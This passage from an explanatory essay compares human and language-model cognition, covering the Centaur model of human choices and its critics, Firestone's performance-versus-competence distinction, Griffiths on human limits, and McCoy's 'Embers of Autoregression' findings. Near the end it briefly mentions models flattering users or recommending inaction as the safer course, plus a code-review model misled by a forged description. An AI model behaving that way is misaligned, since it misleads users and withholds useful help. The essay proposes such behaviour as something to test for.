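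The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of the training data. They scored each model by the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of experiment, scored 0.56. Since e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64 and e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

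Centaur, trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, could also predict choices when the researchers changed the story to magic carpets. It did less well on logic questions based on the US law school admission test, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data. Its score of 1.65 was better than Llama's 1.92 (lower is better). But if the questions had five options, as they do in the real test, a model that gave every option the same probability would have scored ln 5 ≈ 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's score.

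Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) replied in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". A theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur doesn't, because the same training method could produce a model that predicts this pattern just as well, given data from imaginary people whose memories worked that way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks whether Centaur's success reflects human cognition or just what it learned from its training dataset.

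Some evidence suggests that Centaur learned something specific to people. In one experiment, participants predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial player with similar overall statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human choices but only 35% of the artificial ones, much like the original participants. This shows that Centaur is tuned to human behaviour, which Orr and colleagues don't deny, but it doesn't show how people produce that behaviour.

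Another criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. If a person chooses left ten times, then right ten times, and so on, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about 90% of the time. Playing by itself, the same model will choose one side forever. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar problem in Centaur. In a gambling game called the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur won about as many points as people in this task and explored to a similar degree, so the two studies disagree about its exploration, though not necessarily about its score.

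*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) explains why this might happen. Centaur reads a story about someone else taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, but never takes part itself. On this view, the 160 tasks are all a single task for Centaur.

If Centaur predicts people's choices much better than a psychological theory does, the choices contain some regularity that the theory has missed, which psychologists can try to find and explain. But Centaur's accuracy is not evidence that it uses the same heuristics as people. Its developers trained it to answer as people do, so we would expect similar answers whatever process it uses.

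### Performance and competence

Even a clear difference between people and a model may come from the way researchers tested them. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics to this problem. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who gets lost in a very long sentence performs badly but may still know all the grammar it requires. Firestone argued that researchers should give people and machines similar constraints, or adapt the task to suit each, before drawing conclusions about competence.

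One of his examples concerns image-recognition programs, which report a specific object with high confidence in some pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen. People did much better than chance, so they could detect some of what the machine had responded to. The programs had seemed to process images nothing like people do because nobody had asked people a question that would reveal this ability.

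Andrew Lampinen found a similar problem in a comparison of how people and language models handle sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When given a short prompt with some examples, large models did better than the people. His team's experiment with Wason's cards also had an unavoidable difference in how answers were given. People could click on one card and reconsider before choosing the next, while the models had to name both at once.

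Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has made a fair comparison of this kind for Centaur. Centaur reads a description of each experiment, whereas the people often saw pictures and had to respond quickly. In a "go/no-go" task, for instance, people press a key for one signal and hold back for another. The hard part is stopping a movement in time, which a transcript doesn't reproduce. Researchers could give people the same text that Centaur reads and see whether they still behave as they did in the original task.

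Whether performance or competence matters more depends on the purpose of the test. If a model reviewing code misses a security flaw after reading a forged description, its ability to find the flaw under better conditions doesn't help the user. But competence matters for predicting failures in a new situation or choosing a remedy. A model that can use base rates but often doesn't may need only a different prompt, while a model that can't use them will need further training or a calculator.

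### Different limits and different training

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a general reason to expect differences. He argues that three limits shape the human mind. People have little time to learn, since a life contains less than a million hours. They have fixed computing power, because each person has one brain. They also can't copy what they have learned directly into someone else's brain.

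Machines can escape all three limits. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token were a word, a person speaking 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Developers can also add processors and copy everything one system has learned to another.

People and computers have different limits, which favour different methods. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, but only by using an enormous table of solutions. The fastest people take about 50 moves, using memorised steps and intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Their method is far easier for one brain to store and carry out. If human heuristics also save effort, as resource-rational analysis suggests, a machine with different limits does not need the same ones.

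But a machine can acquire a heuristic it doesn't need. Language models learn from text written under human limits, and they could pick up habits that make sense only under those limits. Griffiths also expects machines to resemble people more when they face the same constraints, such as when a program must learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. Reasoning models now face a version of the limit on computation, because every extra step takes time and costs money.

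In 2023, Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a method for finding errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they started from the problem a language model is trained to solve, which is predicting the next piece of text. They therefore expected a model to do worse when the task, the input or the correct answer is rare in text, even if the task is no harder.

They found, for example, that GPT-4 was far better at counting 30 letters than 29, probably because "30" is more common in text. A person might lose count in either case, but wouldn't find 30 easier. Suppose a model's processing of 29 letters favours "29" over "30" by 5 to 3, but "30" is four times as common in its training text. Multiplying these odds gives 12 to 5 in favour of "30", so the model answers "30". This is almost the reverse of base-rate neglect, because the model gives weight to how common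 a number is even though the letters alone determine the answer.

The same thing happened with a simple code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the decoded text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who knows the rule can decode either kind of message letter by letter.

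McCoy's group repeated some of these tests in 2024 with the reasoning model o1. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy at decoding ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to produce more reasoning before answering when the task or the answer was unlikely.

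The later results with "raspberry" and "waspbewwy" suggest that more reasoning can nearly remove this kind of error. A test that records only right and wrong answers may therefore find nothing in recent models. The amount of reasoning a model needs could be a more sensitive measure, as response times are for people.

### What a list of human errors leaves out

Most of the large test batteries, including Malberg's, start from a list of biases that psychologists have named. Such a list is unlikely to include mistakes that people don't make, or make much less often than models, such as answering "no" to both versions of a question or counting 30 letters more accurately than 29. A model could pass every test on the list and still give opposite advice depending on how a user worded a question.

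How models are trained suggests additional tests. Because they are trained on text, it makes sense to try rare words and unlikely answers. When training also uses people's ratings, it makes sense to check whether a model flatters the user or recommends doing nothing because that seems safer. Training on problems with checkable answers may lead a model to apply a well-known solution where it doesn't fit, as o1 did with the altered Linda problem.

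Human biases are still worth testing for in models, because models learn from what people write, and Jones and Steinhardt found real programming failures by starting from these biases. But researchers can also find errors without a theory of how people or models think, as they did with consistency checks on the chess engine.
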